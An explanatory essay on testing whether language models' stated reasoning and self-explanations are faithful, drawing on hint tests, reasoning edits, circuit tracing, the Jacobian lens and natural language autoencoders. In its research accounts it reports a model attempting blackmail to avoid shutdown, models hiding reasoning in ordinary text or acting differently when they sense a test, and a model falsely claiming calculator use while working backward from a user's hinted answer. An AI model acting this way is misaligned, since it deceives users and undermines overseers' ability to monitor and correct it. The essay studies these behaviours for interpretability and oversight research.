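direct effect = P(hinted question, original reasoning) − P(original question, original reasoning)

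indirect effect = P(original question, hinted reasoning) − P(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when neither the question nor the reasoning comes from a run with the hint. The probability rises to 0.35 when the question contains the hint but the reasoning comes from the run without it, and to 0.40 when the question has no hint but the reasoning comes from the run with it. The hint's direct effect is then 0.25, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.30.

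With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. This shows that the text can affect the answer when the hint is absent, but not that the model needed the text when the hint was there, because an argument for option B will tend to make B more likely whatever prompted someone to write it.

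Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission is not a falsehood. Every sentence in the bracket account could be true even if the colleague's remark also played a part. But an incomplete account can be as harmful to the engineer as a false one. If she wants to know whether the lattice is there for strength, she needs to know about the colleague's remark.

Luo and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by making the answer fit the explanation. After the model has answered, a second model lists the factors in the question, deletes those that the explanation didn't credit, and puts the shortened question to the first model in a new conversation. On the questions with planted opinions, this raised the correlation between actual and credited influence from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other. On the stereotype questions, the gains were smaller and less certain. The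 method doesn't address factors that an explanation cites but that had no effect. It also can't delete an influence that isn't in the question, such as a preference the model picked up in training.

The same experiments show that two tests can disagree. When Luo and colleagues told the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed, one model went from acknowledging hints 22.5% of the time to 1.9%, and the other from 12% to zero. Yet the correlations rose to 0.48 and 0.57. Perhaps the instruction made the hints less influential overall, but also made the models less likely to acknowledge the hints they did follow.

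### Editing the written reasoning

The engineer can also keep the brief the same and change the model's visible reasoning. She stops the model before it gives its final design, edits its reasoning and lets it continue. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains that a restarted model can't distinguish the edited reasoning from its own. If the final design stays the same after a drastic edit, it probably didn't depend on the words she changed.

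Lanham and colleagues tried several such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. The filler test is the simplest to score. *CASE* (2026) uses a version in which the score is the share of questions whose answer changes when dots replace the reasoning.

Cutting the reasoning short gives more detail by showing when the answer settles. Suppose a model must answer after reading none of its reasoning, then 20% of it, and so on up to all of it. The share of answers that match the final one might be 40%, 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%. If these figures are plotted as a curve, the area below it is 0.70, and the score is the area above it, 0.30. A model that never changed its answer would score zero. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener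 Soft Execution* (2026) treats a low score as a sign that most of the reasoning rationalizes an answer that was already fixed. The paper measures the share of correct answers instead of the share that match the final one, so its scores also depend on how good the model is at the task.

Lanham and colleagues found that a model's reliance on its reasoning varied widely between tasks and was not closely related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. According to Amii's summary, even removing all of the reasoning changed performance very little on easy tests, while edits caused large drops on hard ones, especially when a mistake came early.

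A model may have used its written reasoning even if editing that reasoning doesn't change its answer. The reasoning may contain the same fact twice, so that deleting one copy has no effect. The model may also notice an edit and correct it. If the engineer changes the camera's weight from 200 grams to 600 in the reasoning, the model may see that the weight is still 200 grams in the brief and use that figure. The test would then count the model as having ignored the reasoning, even though it read it closely.

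A changed answer is also ambiguous, because a row of dots is strange input and may disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Even passing an edit test reveals little about the steps in between. Levy and colleagues' program, which adds ten to every number it writes on its misleading list, would pass because changing one number on the list also changes the later ones. Editing can show that a written square root or cosine affects the answer, but only internal analysis can show whether the model calculated it as described.

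Reasoning that fails the hint test sometimes passes a test based on these edits. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had omitted an influential hint and replaced it with dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% of the time for one small model. The two tests can give different results because a model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer even when that reasoning leaves out the reason for the answer.

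### Predicting what the model will do next

Hint tests also work only if the hint misleads the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect the signal from these tests to vanish as models improve. They propose a test that doesn't require misleading the model. It checks whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer similar questions, as a faithful explanation should.

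In their experiment, a model judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A predictor, which is another model, then sees a similar patient who differs in one or two respects and guesses what the first model will say. It guesses once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

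If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 0.30.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The altered cases were real records from the same datasets, which avoids inventing patients with impossible combinations of symptoms. Explanations helped predict every model's behaviour, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy in absolute terms. They were useful but far from a full guide to behaviour.

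Mayne and colleagues also ran the comparison needed in light of Nisbett and Wilson's study, giving the predictors explanations written by other models that had reached the same answer. A model's own explanations led to better predictions, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, but the result can be explained without it. A model that considers cholesterol important will tend to mention it when explaining an answer and to rely on it in the next case, even if it didn't look back at its first decision to write the explanation. An explanation can therefore be a good predictor without being grounded.

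Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across the income questions, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age changed. This suggests that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh relevant facts.

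Explanations also help people predict a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked human participants and model judges to predict answers to altered yes-or-no questions, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" with "a car" changed to "a sports car". Both groups predicted more accurately when given an explanation. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker model judge and about 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. Explanations written after the answer helped as much as visible reasoning. However, the answers came from older models, and the size of the benefit depended heavily on how the researchers altered the questions.

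When Luo and colleagues applied Mayne and colleagues' score to questions where a planted opinion had flipped the answer, the gain was −0.08 for one model and −0.19 for the other. The first figure could be chance, but the second indicates that readers would have predicted better without the explanation. So explanations can be informative about ordinary cases but misleading when a hidden influence affects the answer. The engineer might use the account to predict how the bracket design will change with a heavier camera or a shorter arm, then run those cases. Good predictions would justify some trust for similar briefs, but not for a brief that contains a colleague's opinion.

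### When the problem is too hard to solve without writing

Developers have been cautious about claiming that visible reasoning is reliable. In its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, was more hopeful in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It concluded that visible reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

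METR suggests treating a model's visible reasoning less as a narrative and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. Using most planted hints requires neither. If a hint says that a professor favors an answer, the model can adopt that answer in a single forward pass, without writing anything about the professor. But in a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results. On this argument, visible reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model could not have solved the problem without it.

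Some evidence supports this. Lanham and colleagues found that their models relied most on written reasoning in two tasks, possibly because the models did poorly on those tasks without it. They considered another explanation, that both tasks involved logic and so tied the answer more closely to the stated steps. But reliance also changed with the model's capability, which fits the first explanation better. METR's experiments appear to support it too. According to a summary by PulseAugur, a research news site, METR found that models' reasoning steps were almost always faithful when the task was complex enough to require them.

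The argument has two limits. First, a model may need to write out its reasoning without a reader being able to understand it. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models hid reasoning steps inside ordinary-looking text. Second, which problems are too hard to solve without written reasoning depends on the model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that in Lanham and colleagues' study, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its written reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did. The larger models probably relied on it less because they could do more of the work without writing it out, so a task that forced a model to write in 2023 may not force a current one to.

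The engineer can check this for her own problem by having the model design the bracket with visible reasoning switched off. If the arms then come out the wrong thickness, the model probably used the written stress calculation to size them, and changing a figure in that calculation should change the drawing. But the model could have chosen the lattice without writing down any reason, because that choice takes only a single word.

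## Comparing the account with the model's internal computation

The model's activations may show why it chose the lattice, even if it made the choice in one forward pass and wrote nothing about it in the brief or the visible reasoning. Researchers can now read part of what activations represent and alter that part to see what changes, so they can compare a model's account of a calculation with the calculation itself.

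### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, completed the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The obvious account is that Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. But it could instead have memorized a similar sentence in training and gone straight from Dallas to Austin.

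The neurons in the model's MLP layers don't help much in deciding between these, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using units called features. The training penalized the network for having many features active at once. As a result, only about 235 of its 30 million features are active on an average token, and many of them respond to one recognizable idea. A person labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. For example, they label it "Texas" if those passages are all about Texas.

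Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to turn these features into a graph. They put the features in place of the MLP layers, which gives them a replacement model. It doesn't match the original exactly, so for each prompt they add correction terms that make up the difference, and they copy the attention weights from the original. Then they draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature that it affects directly:

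arrow = activation of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target

Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a Texas feature has a weight of 0.5. The connection then adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the Texas feature's input. If the Texas feature's total input is high enough, it becomes active too.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. The researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

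In the Dallas graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together lead to "Austin". Arrows also run directly from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the model used the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

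They then took the features that represent California from the same question about Oakland and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas question. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. If Haiku had explained "Austin" by saying that Dallas is in Texas, its explanation would have been right but would have left out the shortcut.

### How Haiku added 36 and 59

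Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Haiku said it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the trace shows that Haiku used a different one.

Haiku worked along two kinds of path at once. On one, features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers that end in 6 and numbers that end in 9 fed a feature for that pair of endings, which fed a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues divide the rough path further, into a moderately precise part and a cruder one.)

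The labels are unusually easy to check in arithmetic, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature was active. They found mistakes this way, including a feature they had labeled as representing sums that end in 5. They had based that label on ordinary text alone, where a 5 so often followed the feature, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

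The interventions supported the graph, but two of them don't rule out the schoolbook method of carrying the one. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as though both numbers ended in 9. A model that carried could also have reached 98, because nine plus nine carries a one too. When they suppressed the feature for the final 9, Haiku answered 91, although two 6s would have given 92, so they warn against reading much into the exact digits.

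A third intervention gives stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the pair of endings, Haiku's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. A separate estimate of the sum's size explains this narrow range better than column addition does. A child who lost the result of the ones column wouldn't know the last digit or whether to carry, so the possible answers would cover a wider range. Suppressing the ones digits also left the features for size mostly intact, and suppressing the features for size didn't affect the path for the last digit.

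The same mechanism also operates outside explicit sums. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a list of scientific references, where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

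Haiku's account and the trace are also about the same calculation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku produced the 95 in the conversation where they asked for the account, and found the same features as when Haiku was given only the sum. Splitting the account into separate claims shows how much of it matches the trace.

| Claim in Haiku's account | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| It added 6 and 9 | Partly right: a feature for that pair of endings led to a final 5 |
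| It carried a 1 | The traced paths don't need this step, because a rough estimate supplies the size of the sum |
| It added 3, 5 and 1 to get the 9 | Features for approximate size combined into a sum near 92 |

Haiku's account is therefore mostly wrong about the algorithm it used, even though its arithmetic is all valid and proves that 95 is correct. A teacher would learn very little from the account about how Haiku adds.

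Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Haiku acquired the two abilities. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas training directly shaped its method of adding, without examples of that method to imitate. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Anyone who has been to school could, like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, have guessed the schoolbook account, so it would have been poor evidence of self-knowledge even if it had been true.

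One sum in one model can't show how often models misdescribe their methods, or that they are unable to describe them. Haiku had answered in a single word, so it had no written steps to report. A model that wrote out the ones column first might actually carry the 1.

The evidence that the model gave a false account of its addition comes from a single conversation, but the finding about how it adds has wider support. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found that language models add using a collection of rough rules about size and final digits.

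### When written steps match the trace

In the addition example, the account came after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also compared Haiku's visible reasoning in three cases with traces of the computation that produced it.

In the first case, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 to solve the problem. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8. The graph shows that this written step was faithful, because Haiku did compute that root to reach its answer.

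In the second, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph also shows no sign of a real calculation, which suggests that Haiku guessed. The graph is weaker evidence than the missing calculator, because the method misses much of what a model computes. The researchers point out that Haiku could, for example, have favoured digits that are common in cosines.

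The third case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5 to reach the final answer. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 made 4. This presented the 4 as following from the cosine, but according to the graph, Haiku had started with the user's 4 and divided it by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to that answer.

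Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8, as the graph predicted. The researchers then changed the problem, much as in the hint tests. Haiku's steps for the cosine always ended at the answer the user suggested. For the square root, Haiku sometimes wavered but always came back to 8. The two kinds of test therefore gave the same result about which steps depended on the hint. The trace also shows that the hint affected those steps through a division that Haiku never wrote down.

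It doesn't explain why Haiku followed the hint at all. The researchers also chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, and they say checking a model without one would be harder.

In the clearest practical example, a medical case, Haiku's account named something that did lead to its answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked Haiku which one other symptom to ask about. Haiku chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question didn't mention preeclampsia, but features representing it were active before Haiku answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku instead asked about decreased appetite, a common sign of the gallbladder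 and bile-duct disorders it had also represented.

Another case was less clear. A man had grown tired and short of breath over a month, and his ankles were swelling. Haiku chose to ask about chest pain, partly because, it said, the answer would significantly change the diagnosis. The researchers could confirm that Haiku had represented both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, because the graph contained features for each. But they couldn't tell whether it had compared how likely chest pain was under each condition, as it claimed. The claim that the drone model rejected solid arms because of their weight would be hard to check for the same reason.

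### What a trace leaves out

The method worked in these cases, but it often doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. If a step in an account is missing from the graph, the model may have skipped it or the method may have missed it.

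One reason is that the graph describes a replacement for the original model. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The correction terms remove the mismatch for any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them, and they sometimes dominate the graph. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a request for malicious software was disguised with scrambled capital letters. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

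Even a perfect match in output wouldn't prove that the two models work the same way. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed greatly after several more layers. Their interventions also freeze part of the computation, so some effects on other features are guaranteed to match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on whether the original model's output changes as predicted. The change from Austin to Sacramento meets that standard.

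The graphs also take the original model's attention weights as given, so they show which information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces its answer, B, to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. If the word "lattice" had already come up in the bracket's reasoning, a graph for its second appearance might likewise show only that the model had copied it.

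The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, but a model sometimes gives an answer because one feature kept another inactive. To find the inactive feature, a researcher has to suspect it already or compare the prompt with another in which that feature is active.

Interpreting the graphs is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of this work, reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Since each graph covers one token, tracing a thousand-token design at two hours a graph would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The engineer would do better to trace a few decisive words, such as the first "lattice", though the model may have made that choice before writing the word.

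### Reading the words a model is ready to use

An easier approach is to read the activations as words. The model already multiplies its final-layer activations by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token it could output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to read activations from earlier layers as words.

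A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number at the end of a process changes when one at the start changes slightly. The researchers compute one from a middle layer to the last layer, for the current token and all later ones. They average it over many positions in a thousand prompts, and use the result like this:

scores for every token = output matrix × average Jacobian × activations

(This leaves out some rescaling.) The highest-scoring tokens are the words that these activations tend to make the model use, now or later, if an occasion arises. A single Jacobian would mix this general tendency with whatever the model was doing in one particular text, and averaging separates the two.

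One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with 8. The word "spider" wasn't in the prompt or the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. Each word has its own direction in the activations, so the researchers could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" and leave the rest unchanged. The model then answered 6.

Across a set of similar questions, exchanging the unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answers, such as 8 for 6. The two exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth if the first worked only because the direction for "spider" already contains some "8". In 50 such questions, exchanging the unspoken step produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

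The lens can also show the order of steps. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the lens's ranking, 21 reached the top first, then 42, then 49, and separate interventions confirmed that these values mattered at those depths. If Opus said that it got 21, doubled it and added 7, the lens would support that sequence but wouldn't show how Opus added 4 and 17. A model may also be least able to report that step, since no single word means, for example, "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The lens only covers concepts that fit in one token, so it could miss such a step whether or not the model can report it.

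### What works without these words

The researchers compare these representations to the "global workspace" in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in separate processes outside awareness, and a small selection of information becomes available to all of them and to speech. To test whether the words in the lens play a similar role, the researchers change them and look at what fails. They don't claim that language models have the brain's architecture.

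In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during all three tasks, but it affected only the first two. So finding "bird" in the lens when the drone model chose a lattice would not show that "bird" influenced the choice.

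A second experiment is more relevant to self-reports. The model continued a text whose lines were about 46 characters long, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. The same change now made it answer 65.

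So the question led the model to represent the number in a form it could report, and the researchers could then change the report without changing the line breaks. The original answer of 46 was accurate, but it depended on a representation that the model didn't use to place the line breaks. An accurate report of a quantity therefore doesn't show that the model used the representation behind the report in its work.

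The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest words in the lens at every token, except words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text, deciding whether a sentence was acceptable English and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at multi-step questions, analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets, where it fell well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The effect on mathematical word problems was in between, and it was much smaller when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits METR's view of visible reasoning as a scratchpad.

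In the workspace layers, these words explain at most about 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would. To test how much they affect the model's answers, the researchers built representations of unspoken steps by another method and split each one into the part that the lens can express and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended on 61% of questions. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the first part from changing in response.

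The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, exchanges succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and number words did poorly. The lens also gives only a list of words, so readers have to guess how they are related. In one test of Opus 4.6, the model replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct one without saying so. The lens showed "hiding" when the model called the tool, before the wrong result had come back, so the word probably didn't reflect an intention to deceive. The researchers attribute it to the model's instructions, which presented its tool calls as private.

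### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead of lists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2026. Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe how they work and then criticize them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

The method uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in four or five short fragments. The second receives only this description and produces an estimate of the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the squared distance between the original activation and the estimate.

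The usual score compares this distance with the error of a system that always guesses the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 50 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 15, the score is 0.7. A perfect copy would score 1. For Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8, each measured at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The calculation compares only activations, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true.

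This objective doesn't require readable English either, since a private code would work just as well if the second copy could decode it. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text before each activation, then penalized the first copy for drifting far from that style. The descriptions may therefore resemble summaries partly because the copies were first trained on summaries.

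In one case, a model called a rigged tool, ignored the result and repeated its own earlier answer. According to the descriptions of its activations, it was using a cached answer instead of the tool's result. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the computation with attribution graphs, like the one for Dallas. A description of where an answer came from is much closer to what the engineer wants than the word "hiding".

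### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine one that reads, roughly, "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. If someone changed the second half to "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the reconstruction score would change only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, so a false explanation could score as well as a true one.

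Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results partly support this. They removed single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations became. Removing true claims did the most damage, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that a test of truth would treat all false claims alike, while this one gives partial credit for being close. The differences were also noisy, and the rate of invented details didn't fall during training. None of the removed claims was about the model's own processing, which an account of problem-solving would need to describe.

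The case studies test the objection better because they check descriptions by other means. For the rigged tool, the attribution graphs supported a claim about what the activation did. In another case, descriptions from early versions of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt indicated this. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In both cases, the evidence that the descriptions were right came from other sources.

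The researchers also edited descriptions. In a simple game, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", rebuilt an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two activations to alter the model. The model's choices changed in the direction that the edited word's meaning predicts, so the result goes beyond identification. A similar edit could change a planned rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the game result as evidence that the description reveals what the model believes before it chooses. Šekrst and Geld answer that the activation might instead represent the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, in which case the edit would have had the same effect. They seem right that the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

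The objection holds against any single sentence that has passed only the rebuilding test. Neither the objection nor the successful cases establish how often the sentences are right. According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic itself advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming findings by another method.

But an explanation that makes two causal claims may need two interventions to test it. Šekrst and Geld contrast "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, but only the first describes its role in the answer. Replacing Texas with California doesn't show which description fits better, since Haiku would answer "Sacramento" either way. The evidence that Haiku reached Texas through Dallas comes from the other experiment, in which suppressing Dallas weakened Texas.

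Šekrst and Geld worry most about cases where no independent check is available, such as a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. The descriptions suggested this belief more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The same pattern would have appeared if the model had represented only that the prompts looked artificial.

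The Jacobian lens provides some evidence from a different model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it the means to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs with the words suppressed, and in none without the suppression. So something in the model was marking the situation as unreal, and this affected what it did. But the suppressed words included both "fictional" and "experiment", so the result doesn't show whether the model believed it was being tested or believed it was reading fiction. To separate the two, researchers would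 need situations in which only one is true, such as an openly invented story that isn't a test.

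## Calibrating the tests on models whose procedure is known

Nobody knows how the model really designed the bracket, so no test of its account can compare it with the real procedure. If a test and the account disagree, either could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a procedure themselves, training a model on examples of it without ever stating it in words, and asking the model to describe what it does. They can then check the description against the procedure they chose.

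The procedure has to be hard to guess, or a correct description proves little. The model also has to describe it in a conversation that doesn't contain its earlier answers, because it could work out a simple procedure from enough examples. Training rewards only the right outputs, so a model may learn to produce them by a method of its own, as Haiku did with addition. The experimenter might then mark a true description of that method wrong.

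### Random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. The character always prefers the option with the higher score:

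score = sum of (weight × value) over the five attributes

Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 makes square feet and decibels comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area, 20 for ceiling height, 90 for natural light, −10 for quiet and 40 for walkability. Condo A's values, in the same order, are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, so it scores −48 + 10 + 27 − 6 + 20 = 3. Condo B's are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, so it scores −12 + 10 + 36 − 9 + 4 = 29, and Macbeth chooses it over A.

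The models were given 50 such choices for each character, 5,000 in all, but never the weights. General knowledge would not have helped them guess that this Macbeth dislikes large condos.

After training, the models made new choices, and the researchers calculated which weights best predicted them. These are the weights the models actually used. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They didn't ask which option it would choose, so that it couldn't infer its preferences from its own choice. They asked ten times for each character and averaged the answers.

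| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported by the original, untrained model and weights used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights used, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row serves as a comparison, like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's study. The original models had the same background information about condos and Macbeth as the trained ones, but their reports were almost uncorrelated with the weights in use. The trained models' reports must therefore reflect something they learned from the choices. With a correlation of 0.54, those reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² = 0.29), so an individual report can still be far off.

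For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used the random weights they had started from as the correct answers, not the slightly different weights the models had ended up with. The models' weights probably differed from the random ones in the direction of common sense, and the researchers didn't want to teach the models to report common sense.

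They then tested 100 new characters for whom the models had no trained preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is the most useful to the engineer, because nobody trained her model's preferences about brackets. It is also the least secure, because the weights were not set at random and the models could guess them. If a model predicts from general knowledge of *Les Misérables* that Valjean would want cheap cereal, it will both choose cheap cereal and report that price matters to him. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to use the scale, for instance that a character who likes low prices should have a weight of −80 for price rather than 80.

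Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might also teach it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without any link between the two abilities, in which case the model's report would be faithful but not grounded.

### Does the report use the same preferences as the choice?

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a link by repeating the experiment on models whose internals they could examine. Their largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, is the one that learned to choose well long before its reports became accurate. This gave them two checkpoints (copies saved during training) that chose well, an early one with poor reports and a later one with accurate ones.

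Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters ended up using weights that had a correlation of about 0.9 with the hidden ones, but only the largest model began to report its new preferences accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights correlated negatively with the weights used, so the reports tended to reverse the models' preferences. The researchers can't fully explain this.

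They had trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer, and kept the original weights fixed. The new preferences therefore had to be in the adapter, and the researchers could find out where by removing it a few layers at a time. The removals took effect five or six layers closer to the start of the network in the later checkpoint than in the early one, which suggests that the preferences had moved in that direction. Perhaps a preference stored late in the network can still affect a choice between A and B, but comes too late for the layers needed to describe it.

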